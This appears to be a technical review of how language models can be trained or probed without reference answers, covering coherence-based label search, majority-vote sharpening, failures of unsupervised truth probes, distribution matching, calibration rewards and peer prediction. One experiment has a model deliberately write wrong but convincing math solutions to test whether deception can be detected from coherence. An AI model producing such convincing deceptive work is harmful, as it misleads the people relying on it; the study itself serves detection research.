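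A code built from the model's probabilities can encode the whole set of answers in about $-\chi(a)$ bits, so the most coherent set has the shortest description. That set need not contain the most popular answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Another 35% put mustard on burgers, and 35% put ketchup on chips, but only 17.5% do both. Mayonnaise is the less popular choice for each food, but using it on both is the most coherent pair of answers, at 1.74 bits compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

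Truth tends to have a short description because many true answers follow from a few rules. If a model can predict the correct labels of 1,000 arithmetic claims almost perfectly, flipping 50 labels at random adds about 280 bits to the description, which now has to specify which 50 are wrong. Searching for the shortest description removes such errors. Systematic errors add much less to the description. If the labels are wrong exactly where someone forgot to carry a digit, one extra rule describes all 50 errors, and a model that has seen the mistake often enough may need only a few bits for it.

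Qiu and colleagues apply the same framework to other methods. They treat debate, in which two copies of a model revise their arguments about a claim in response to each other, as a search for a coherent pair of arguments. Their own algorithm, a form of Gibbs sampling, extends this search to many questions. It repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. The answers can be free-form as well as "True" or "False".

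### What the theorem proves

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner that has $N$ labelled examples. The learner considers every possible set of answers and chooses the one with the highest accuracy on those examples after subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\text{penalty}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(a) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's true accuracy that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The penalty can use any prior $P$, but the bound is highest for the prior closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution the true answers come from. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This is a reasonable assumption, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

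The guarantee is easier to read when every question has exactly one correct answer. Let $L$ be the number of bits that the prior needs to describe all the correct answers. Leaving out terms that become negligible, the theorem then says

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}} - L\sqrt{\frac{2}{N \log_2(1/\delta)}}.$$

A prior that makes the truth shorter to describe gives a better guarantee.

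The proof requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than $L$, which is a severe condition. If the correct answers take 300 bits, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ might be 3,000, so the guarantee can fail with probability at most $2^{-3000}$. With 60,000 labelled examples, the middle term is then 0.32 and the last term 0.03, for a guaranteed accuracy of 65%. With 6,000, the theorem gives no guarantee. The prior affects only the last term, which the condition forces to be small compared with the middle term.

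Proposition 5.4 in the same paper is more useful in practice because it allows an ordinary $\delta$. With the same 300 bits and 60,000 examples, it guarantees an accuracy of about 86% with 95% probability. It also needs labels, and 1,200 of them are too few for it to give any guarantee.

Qiu and colleagues note that their theorem compares priors by a lower bound on accuracy, so a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on typical problems. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

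### What remains a conjecture

ICM has no labelled examples and no term for accuracy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Conjecture 5.9 is meant to close the gap. It starts from an identity that holds for any two sets of data:

$$\log P(\text{new} \mid \text{old}) + \log P(\text{old}) = \log P(\text{new}) + \log P(\text{old} \mid \text{new}).$$

The data the model has already learned from are fixed, so choosing the most probable new answers given those data means finding answers that are simple in themselves and also predict the data well. Checking how well the answers predict the data resembles testing accuracy on labelled examples.

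The conjecture is that maximising coherence alone becomes equivalent to the learner in the theorem as the datasets grow, provided the number of new questions is right. The argument relies on two unproved approximations, namely that the total training loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors and that averages per question stabilise as the number of questions increases.

Even a proof would leave a problem with the word "labelled", because a pretrained model's old data are mostly web pages and books, whose reference answers aren't necessarily true. To the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent, Qiu and colleagues reply that most false systems contradict the pretraining data and therefore score badly. They also require the truth to have a shorter description than a typical set of answers drawn from the prior, and accept that otherwise the search may settle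 on something coherent and false. This condition seems too weak. The search looks for the most coherent set of answers, and the truth could be much more coherent than a typical set but still less coherent than some false one.

### Experiments on the theory

The paper describes its small experiments as preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, having been told to make the deceptive ones wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. When it scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable, and a score based on this difference separated the honest solutions from the deceptive ones. The small model could hardly have checked the mathematics itself, so this result supports the idea that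 errors show up in how answers fit together. It is unknown whether the method would work on mistakes that a model was not told to make.

In another experiment, researchers ran the Gibbs sampler for 40 rounds on 100 GSM8K questions, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. With the sampler's answers as examples in its prompt, the model's accuracy on 200 other questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. The model's developer reports 44.4% on this benchmark under different test conditions, so the method may have recovered an ability the model already had. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, highly coherent set with low accuracy. To prevent this, the researchers drew half of the new answers as if the sampler had just begun.

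A third test compared priors. The coherence scores from larger base models agreed better with public rankings of eight chatbots, and this trend was weakest when the priors were models trained on human preferences. The theory predicts that base models make good priors, but the rankings measure which responses people like, which is only a rough proxy for truth.

The sampler can also make answers coherent in ways unrelated to truth. Qiu and colleagues ran it for 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve scientific questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The emotional answers barely changed, while the scientific answers drifted towards them in style. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe this set-up as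 lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

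## The argument that internal signals only amplify existing beliefs

Confidence rewards, majority votes and searches for coherent labels all use only a model and unlabelled questions. Critics object that no calculation on these inputs can show which answers are correct, so training can only move probability onto responses the model already favoured, which researchers call *sharpening*. The objection draws support from an analysis of how training changes a model's responses to a single question, and from a more general argument about what any method could learn without reference answers.

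### How a vote turns into certainty

He and colleagues put the majority-vote reward into the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the model's probability, a full step to the best policy changes that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. The probabilities of the other answers all shrink in the same proportion.

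Suppose a model is asked to compute 417 × 38 + 256. It gives the wrong answer, 16,112, in 40% of its attempts and the correct answer, 16,102, in 35%. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.72.

| Full steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,112 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 16,102 (correct) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.011 |

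At the start, the model was nearly as likely to give the correct answer as the wrong one. After four steps, it would give the correct answer about once in 64 attempts.

Confidence rewards have much the same effect, though the formula differs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the reward is the log-probability of a whole response under the starting model, a full step raises every response's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. He and colleagues fit most internal rewards into one general formula and extend their analysis to those rewards.

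These rewards don't always amplify the same answer, though. Voting rewards the most common answer, while log-probability rewards the most probable single response. If a model reaches the correct answer, 16,102, by many different routes and the wrong answer, 16,112, always by the same route, voting could reward the correct answer while log-probability rewards the wrong one.

### When the convergence theorem holds

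He et al. prove that repeated voting and updating drive the majority answer's share to 1. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share increases in every round.

An increase in every round isn't enough. A share could go from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, halving its distance from 0.50 each time, and rise forever without passing 0.50. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption. It writes each real update as a fraction $\eta_k$ of the full step,

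$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,\big(p^*_{k+1} - p_k\big),$$

where $p^*_{k+1}$ is the share after a full step, and it requires $\eta_k$ to stay above some fixed positive number $\eta_{\min}$. Under that condition the share does converge to 1, although one bound in the proof contains a slip. The distance from 1 shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

$$1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p_0},$$

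where $p_0$ is the starting share. The published bound has 1 in place of $p_0$, which overstates the speed at the beginning. The theorem's convergence rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$ or 0.37 in the example, applies only to full steps and only once the share is close to 1. In the table, the first step leaves 59% of the distance and the fourth leaves 38%.

Real gradient steps may not satisfy the stronger assumption. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that under GRPO, the advantage of responses that agree with the majority goes to zero as the majority grows, while the penalty on dissenting responses grows without limit. When the majority's share is 0.97, the advantages are +0.18 and −5.7. But dissenting responses are then rare, so the average gradient still shrinks. For a toy model whose only parameter is the log-odds of the majority answer, the expected gradient is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.49 at a share of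 0.40 and 0.03 at 0.999. A full step always adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds, so the real step becomes an ever smaller fraction of a full step and no fixed $\eta_{\min}$ exists. The toy model's share still tends to 1, but more slowly than the theorem predicts. Optimizers that rescale small gradients can partly offset this slowdown.

He et al. checked the convergence by training on one MATH-500 problem at a time, with 1,024 samples in each vote. On all four problems they tried, the initial majority answer stayed in the lead throughout and grew from 7–15% of the samples to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

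A stable majority is much less likely with ordinary sample sizes. In the example, the correct answer would win about 3% of votes among 1,024 samples, but more than 40% of votes among eight samples. If it won the first vote, a full step would raise its probability to 0.59 and cut the wrong answer's to 0.25, and it would then win most later votes. Training would still amplify one of the model's existing answers, but luck in the early votes would help decide which one. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids assuming a stable majority by using the reward averaged over all possible votes, and proves that the policy converges to the answer that was most likely at the start. That result describes the average update, whereas a real run follows one particular series of votes.

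The derivation also updates the reference model after each round. He et al. start from an objective that penalises distance from a fixed reference policy, but their formula for one step measures distance from the current policy. With a fixed reference and the same majority answer, the best policy is the same in every round. The odds of that answer rise only once, by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the wrong answer's probability stays at 0.64. When the reference is updated after each round, the penalty no longer counts the distance already covered, so four rounds with $\beta = 1$ have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.25$.

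A fixed reference therefore limits how much training can amplify any answer, right or wrong. The limit can be very high if $\beta$ is small. Runs without a KL penalty, such as the one by Wilson and colleagues, have no such limit.

### Knowledge that is hard to reach

Huang and colleagues argue that sharpening can still be useful because its benefit is computational. According to the data-processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about its source, so a model shouldn't learn anything new by training on its own outputs. But training can make the model's most probable response easier to find. Calculating the probability a model gives to any one response is easy, while finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every model. Training can do much of this search in advance and store the result in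 the model's parameters. It doesn't have to complete the search, because once a response has more than half of the probability, picking the most probable token at each step will produce it.

They tested the idea without training by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better answers than picking the most probable token at each step. For one small model, correct solutions to MATH problems also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. However, Jayalath and colleagues saw no benefit from choosing the sample with the lowest perplexity.

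A search by sampling can only find responses that the model sometimes writes. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the starting model and $y^*(x)$ is its most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 1/100 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. If the probability is 1/10 on half of the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, the coefficient is 505, because the difficult prompts dominate the average.

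They prove that for some families of models, any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to this coefficient. A simple method that comes close to this limit draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it kept. About 460 samples give a 99% chance of drawing a response with probability 1/100 at least once, but a response with probability one in a million requires 4.6 million.

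The guarantee for reinforcement learning adds a margin condition, which requires the top response to be at least $1+\gamma$ times as likely as any other. The number of samples needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$. If the top two responses have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, then $\gamma$ is at most $1/7$, and $1/\gamma^2$ is at least 49. A method that deliberately explores unlikely responses can work without coverage if the family of models has a suitable structure.

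These results all concern the most probable response, which Huang and colleagues assume tends to be good. If each answer to the sum in the example came from a single response, coverage would be excellent, and a perfectly sharpened model would answer 16,112 every time.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study whether a model's own judgements actually favour better responses. In their framework, the model checks its responses, filters or reweights them, and trains on the result. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in average quality that the filtering produces. If $u$ is a response's quality and $w$ is the weight the model's check gives it,

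$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Suppose a model gets 40% of its sums right, and its check accepts 80% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 64% are correct, which is a gap of 24 points over the model's original 40%. The gap would be zero if the check accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, and a check that accepted wrong solutions more often would make the model worse.

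Song and colleagues found that small models failed to improve themselves in this way, and that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, grew with pretraining compute. When they repeated the procedure, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds. If the check made independent mistakes each time, a second round in the example would raise accuracy from 64% to 83%. The stall suggests that the mistakes persist, and that the model will again accept most of the wrong solutions left after one round.

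### Two worlds with the same training run

The sharpening analysis describes particular rewards, but a more general argument covers every method that uses only a model and unlabelled questions, whatever the reward.

Imagine two worlds where people have written exactly the same text, but life began at deep-sea vents in the first and in pools on land in the second. Pretraining produces the same model in both. If a researcher in each world then trains that model with the same method, the same unlabelled questions and the same random numbers, the trained models are also identical. Suppose the trained model answers "vents" with probability $q$ when asked where life began. Its accuracy on that question is $q$ in the first world and at most $1 - q$ in the second. The two accuracies add up to at most 1, so no method can do better than 50% in both worlds.

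Drawing more samples doesn't help distinguish the two worlds, because the same model produces the samples in both. Searching for coherent labels doesn't help either, because the same labels are the most coherent in both.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point about voting on questions with two possible answers. A vote can be wrong because the samples misrepresent the model's preference, or because the preference itself is wrong. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote among $m$ samples misses the model's preferred answer is at most

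$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.40$, this bound means that a vote among 65 samples is wrong at least 72% of the time, and a vote among 513 more than 99.99% of the time. The paper concludes that nobody can generally identify a wrong preference without external supervision, because a wrong but decisive majority looks just like a correct one. It therefore proposes a training method that reduces only the harm from sampling error.

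### Features that pass for truth

Even within one world, a model may represent many features besides truth that pass the same test. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves this for CCS, which trains a probe on hidden states to give a statement and its negation opposite labels.

Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains an odd number of letters. Let the probe output $p^+ = h$ for the "Yes" statement and $p^- = 1-h$ for the "No" statement. Both parts of the CCS loss are then zero:

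$$\big[h - (1 - (1-h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

This probe has the lowest possible loss, but its output depends only on whether the number of letters is odd. A second theorem, which uses a loss slightly corrected to treat "true" and "false" symmetrically, shows that reversing any probe's verdicts on any subset of questions leaves the loss unchanged. For $N$ questions, this gives $2^N$ sets of verdicts with the same loss.

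These theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never find them. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They argue that the result then depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm, that no sound argument guarantees a probe that tracks the truth, and that their experiments sometimes produced probes that didn't.

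In one experiment, researchers used hidden states from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard methods for grouping data without labels all fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two standard methods grouped the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did so perfectly.

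Somebody's opinion is a more realistic distraction than "Banana", which a developer would notice. Another version of the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her randomly chosen view of the review. The methods predicted Alice's view instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that this result doesn't prove the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because they may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

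In a subtler test, the prompt contained examples of Alice sorting texts by topic but never gave her answer to the question itself. She sorted the texts correctly, except that she deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes followed her pattern, getting the company texts wrong while still doing well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

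Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout the experiments, so the hidden states still contained the information that the unsupervised methods missed. On TruthfulQA, where the researchers added no distraction, accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal interpretations. A developer without labels would have no principled way to choose between the prompts with and without that request.

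One possible reply, which the paper attributes to Burns, is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so a developer could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting internet text requires a model to keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They expect the problem to affect more sophisticated methods too, and Canavan and colleagues later found that distracting features interfere with a wider range of techniques.

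### What the argument leaves out

The convergence theorem treats each question in isolation, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson and colleagues found that, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. By a first-order estimate, the whole update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the questions in their first batch that had a wrong majority answer, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

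This also helped on questions outside the training set. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately couldn't have produced this improvement.

However, much of the overall gain looks like sharpening. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples by less than 3. Training on reference answers raised single-answer accuracy by 26 points and 64-sample vote accuracy by 10, so it did far more to change which answer the model gave most often.

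Wrong labels cancel out only if the errors are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels and comparing the direction of the resulting update with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the score at about 1, but flipping 20% by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly the wrong way (−0.13). Votes alone can't show which kind of error a model is making, because a shared misconception can produce the same agreement as a well-known fact.

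The two-worlds argument also has a gap, because it assumes that both worlds contain the same text. If life had begun in pools, the chemistry of cells and the oldest rocks might look different, biologists would have written different papers, and pretraining would have produced a different model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* relies on such prior learning, since it treats correctness and truthfulness as concepts that a pretrained model already has. Qiu and colleagues likewise say that the supervision comes from the pretrained model, and they call the whole training process semi-supervised even though its last stage uses no labels.

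This is a good reply, and it narrows what the two-worlds argument proves. The argument shows that no method can work whatever the truth is, but a method could still work in most worlds where people would have written the text we have. If a model's firm preferences are right 80% of the time on some class of questions, amplifying them will usually help. But a researcher needs some answers from outside the model to find out whether the figure is 80% or 30%.

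The reply is even stronger for mathematics, because 417 × 38 + 256 can't equal 16,112 in any possible world. The correct answer follows from rules that a model may already know, even if most of its attempts misapply them. Longer reasoning, more samples and comparisons between attempts can help the model derive consequences it hadn't yet drawn from those rules. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits information and not computation.

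The same could happen to some extent with the origin of life. A model might combine published results from geology and biochemistry that no researcher has put together, and find that one proposed pathway is impossible. But if deciding whether life began in vents or pools depends on a measurement nobody has made, further computation on the existing text can't settle it.

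## Training targets for questions with no true answer

If there is no fact about whether voting should be compulsory, a developer can't reward correct answers but still has to decide how a model should respond. Researchers have proposed training the model to give each answer as often as people do, to state its uncertainty honestly, or to explain that the question is unsettled. They have also proposed scoring the model's answer by how it relates to other respondents' answers.

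### Matching the answers people give

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that training on human preferences usually fits a model to the average person and treats disagreement as noise. One alternative they propose is *distributional pluralism*, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population answers "true" to "Voting should be compulsory", the model should answer "true" 60% of the time.

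The ordinary pretraining loss already has this effect. Suppose the training data contain one answer from each person, and the model gives "true" a probability of $q$. The average loss and its derivative are

$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = -\frac{0.6}{q} + \frac{0.4}{1-q}.$$

The derivative is zero only at $q = 0.6$. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.984 at $q = 0.9$, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. The same holds for any number of answers. If a share $p_k$ of people give answer $k$ and the model gives it a probability of $q_k$, then

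$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Training can't change $H(p)$, the entropy of people's answers, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the population's shares. If people split 60/40 between two answers, a model that reaches this minimum gives those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

A majority-vote reward raises the share of "true" answers from 60% to 99% in four full steps with $\beta = 1$, nearly eliminating the split. Using real people's answers in the reward wouldn't prevent this. If the model said "true" with probability $q$ and earned 1 for matching a randomly chosen person and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when the model always says "true". So it matters how training uses people's answers, as well as where the answers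 come from.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested cross-entropy on 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. In one question, for example, 53.8% of respondents said education spending should be a top priority for the government. Jo fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the answer shares for 70% of the questions. Jo measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. On unseen questions, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. However, rescaling the original model's confidence by the same factor on every question reduced it to 0.17. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from correcting the model's general level of confidence, and the rest from what it learned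 about opinions.

A developer would also need the model to predict opinions on questions that no survey has asked. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models predicted responses fairly well for new countries but less well for new questions. Training can also have side effects. When Jo trained a model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model lost some of its creative ability.

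Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained on a much wider range of material, with more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the examples contain a series of answers from one person. The model reads a task description and some of that person's answers, and is trained with cross-entropy to predict the next one. The researchers compared the resulting models with the original pretrained models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how well three versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, which was not in the training data. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the person's actual answer.

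| Version of the model | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Typical probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.1 | 1.50 | 22% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4 | 4.10 | 2% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6 | 1.36 | 26% |

The instruction-tuned model picked the right answer almost as often as the other models, but it gave far too little probability to the answers it didn't pick. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons across models and tasks, and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability it mostly helped or made no difference, so the loss of accuracy seems specific to tasks where people's answers vary.

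The main objection to distribution matching is that somebody has to choose the population. Suppose 80% of people in one country support compulsory voting and 40% in another. Weighting the countries equally produces a target of 60%, but weighting them by population produces 76% if the first has nine times as many people. Training with cross-entropy will fit a model to either target. The *Roadmap* asks whose answers a general assistant should match, and notes that a harmful opinion would appear in the model's answers as often as people hold it.

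One option is *steerable pluralism*, in which the model answers from a perspective the user requests, such as that of a country, a political tradition or the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of this. But most people who ask about compulsory voting won't name a perspective, so the developer still has to choose a default.

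Even with the right population, sampling is an odd way to answer a single user, because it gives them a flat "true" or "false" at random. The model could instead report that about 60% of people agree that voting should be compulsory. That is a factual claim that a survey can check, but it doesn't answer whether voting should be compulsory.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

A model could also learn to state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, encourages guessing. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-supported answer, and admitting ignorance receives the same reward as a wrong answer.

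Forecasters avoid this problem with *proper scoring rules*. Let $a$ be 1 if an answer turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the confidence that the model states. A penalty $S(q, a)$ is proper if a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct can do no better than to state $q = p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[S(p, a)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[S(q, a)\big] \quad \text{for every } q.$$

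The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q - a)^2$. Suppose a model answers a certain type of sum correctly 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Brier score if correct | Brier score if wrong | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a model is right 70% of the time, its expected Brier score is lowest when its stated confidence is 70%. The absolute error, $|q - a|$, is not a proper scoring rule, because its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence is 100%. Cross-entropy is proper, like the Brier score, so it preserves a 60/40 split in people's answers.

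Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Without the first term, it could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would cause a similar problem. An answer given with an honest confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

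They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They trained it separately on mathematics. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy (%), usual reward | Accuracy (%), RLCR | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
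|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9 | 56.2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5 | 50.9 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

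However, RLCR needs a stored answer to compute $a$. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but evidence about the origin of life may take decades to arrive, or never arrive. For the voting claim, $a$ has no value. Using the majority answer instead of a stored answer would train the model to overstate its confidence. If a model says "true" in 60% of its attempts, the majority of 64 attempts will be "true" more than nine times in ten, so the Brier score would reward a stated confidence above 90%.

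A developer could instead train on questions with known outcomes and hope that honest uncertainty carries over to questions without them. The table offers some support for this, since RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets. But errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large, and Damani and colleagues note that a model may remain highly confident in several contradictory answers. The approach is still worth trying for the origin of life, but it is unclear what the confidence would refer to for the voting claim. A moral realist could read 60% as the probability that voting really should be compulsory. Anyone else would need another reading, such as the share of people who agree, in which case the model would be predicting a survey result.

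### Scoring answers against other respondents

Survey researchers have a similar problem, because they can't check whether people hold the opinions they state. *Peer prediction* addresses this by paying respondents according to how their answers relate to other people's. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, explain that the original method required the organiser to know the beliefs that respondents shared before forming their own opinions. Dražen Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian truth serum* removed this requirement. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each option.

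Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of respondents who choose answer $k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who chooses $k$ and predicts shares $y_j$ receives

$$u = \underbrace{\log \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \log \frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

The information score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The prediction score is highest, at zero, when a respondent exactly predicts the share of people who give each answer.

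Suppose everyone knows that support for compulsory voting is either 80% or 40%, and thinks the two are equally likely before considering their own opinion. Supporters treat their own view as evidence of high support. By Bayes' rule, they raise the probability of the 80% figure to two thirds and predict 67% support on average. Opponents lower that probability to one quarter and predict 50%.

| Actual support | Geometric mean prediction for "true" | Information score for "true" | Information score for "false" |
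|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | +0.24 | −0.59 |
| 40% | 56% | −0.34 | +0.34 |

A supporter expects a score of $\frac{2}{3}(0.24) + \frac{1}{3}(-0.34) = +0.05$ from answering "true" and −0.28 from answering "false". An opponent expects +0.11 from "false" and −0.19 from "true". Both get their highest expected score by answering honestly, even though they disagree, and the calculation uses no fact about how voting should work.

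Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain why this happens in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. People who hold an opinion think it more common than people who don't, so they expect the average prediction to underestimate it. By contrast, a reward for agreeing with the majority tempts anyone who expects to be in the minority to lie.

Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning that each respondent does best by being honest if everyone else is. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and treat their own opinions as evidence about others' opinions. It also requires a large group. In a three-person example from Witkowski and Parkes, a respondent expects a total score of −0.45 for answering honestly and +0.30 for answering dishonestly.

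Other equilibria exist, and some convey no information. If everyone answers "true" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and the score is zero. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, the score is also zero. Both score lower on average than honesty. But if everyone states the opposite of their real opinion, the scores are exactly as high as if everyone were honest.

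The method has worked with people despite these idealised assumptions. Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of names and terms, a third of which were invented, and asked which ones they recognised. People who could earn a bonus for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group, even when they also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know. A related method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote on questions with known answers.

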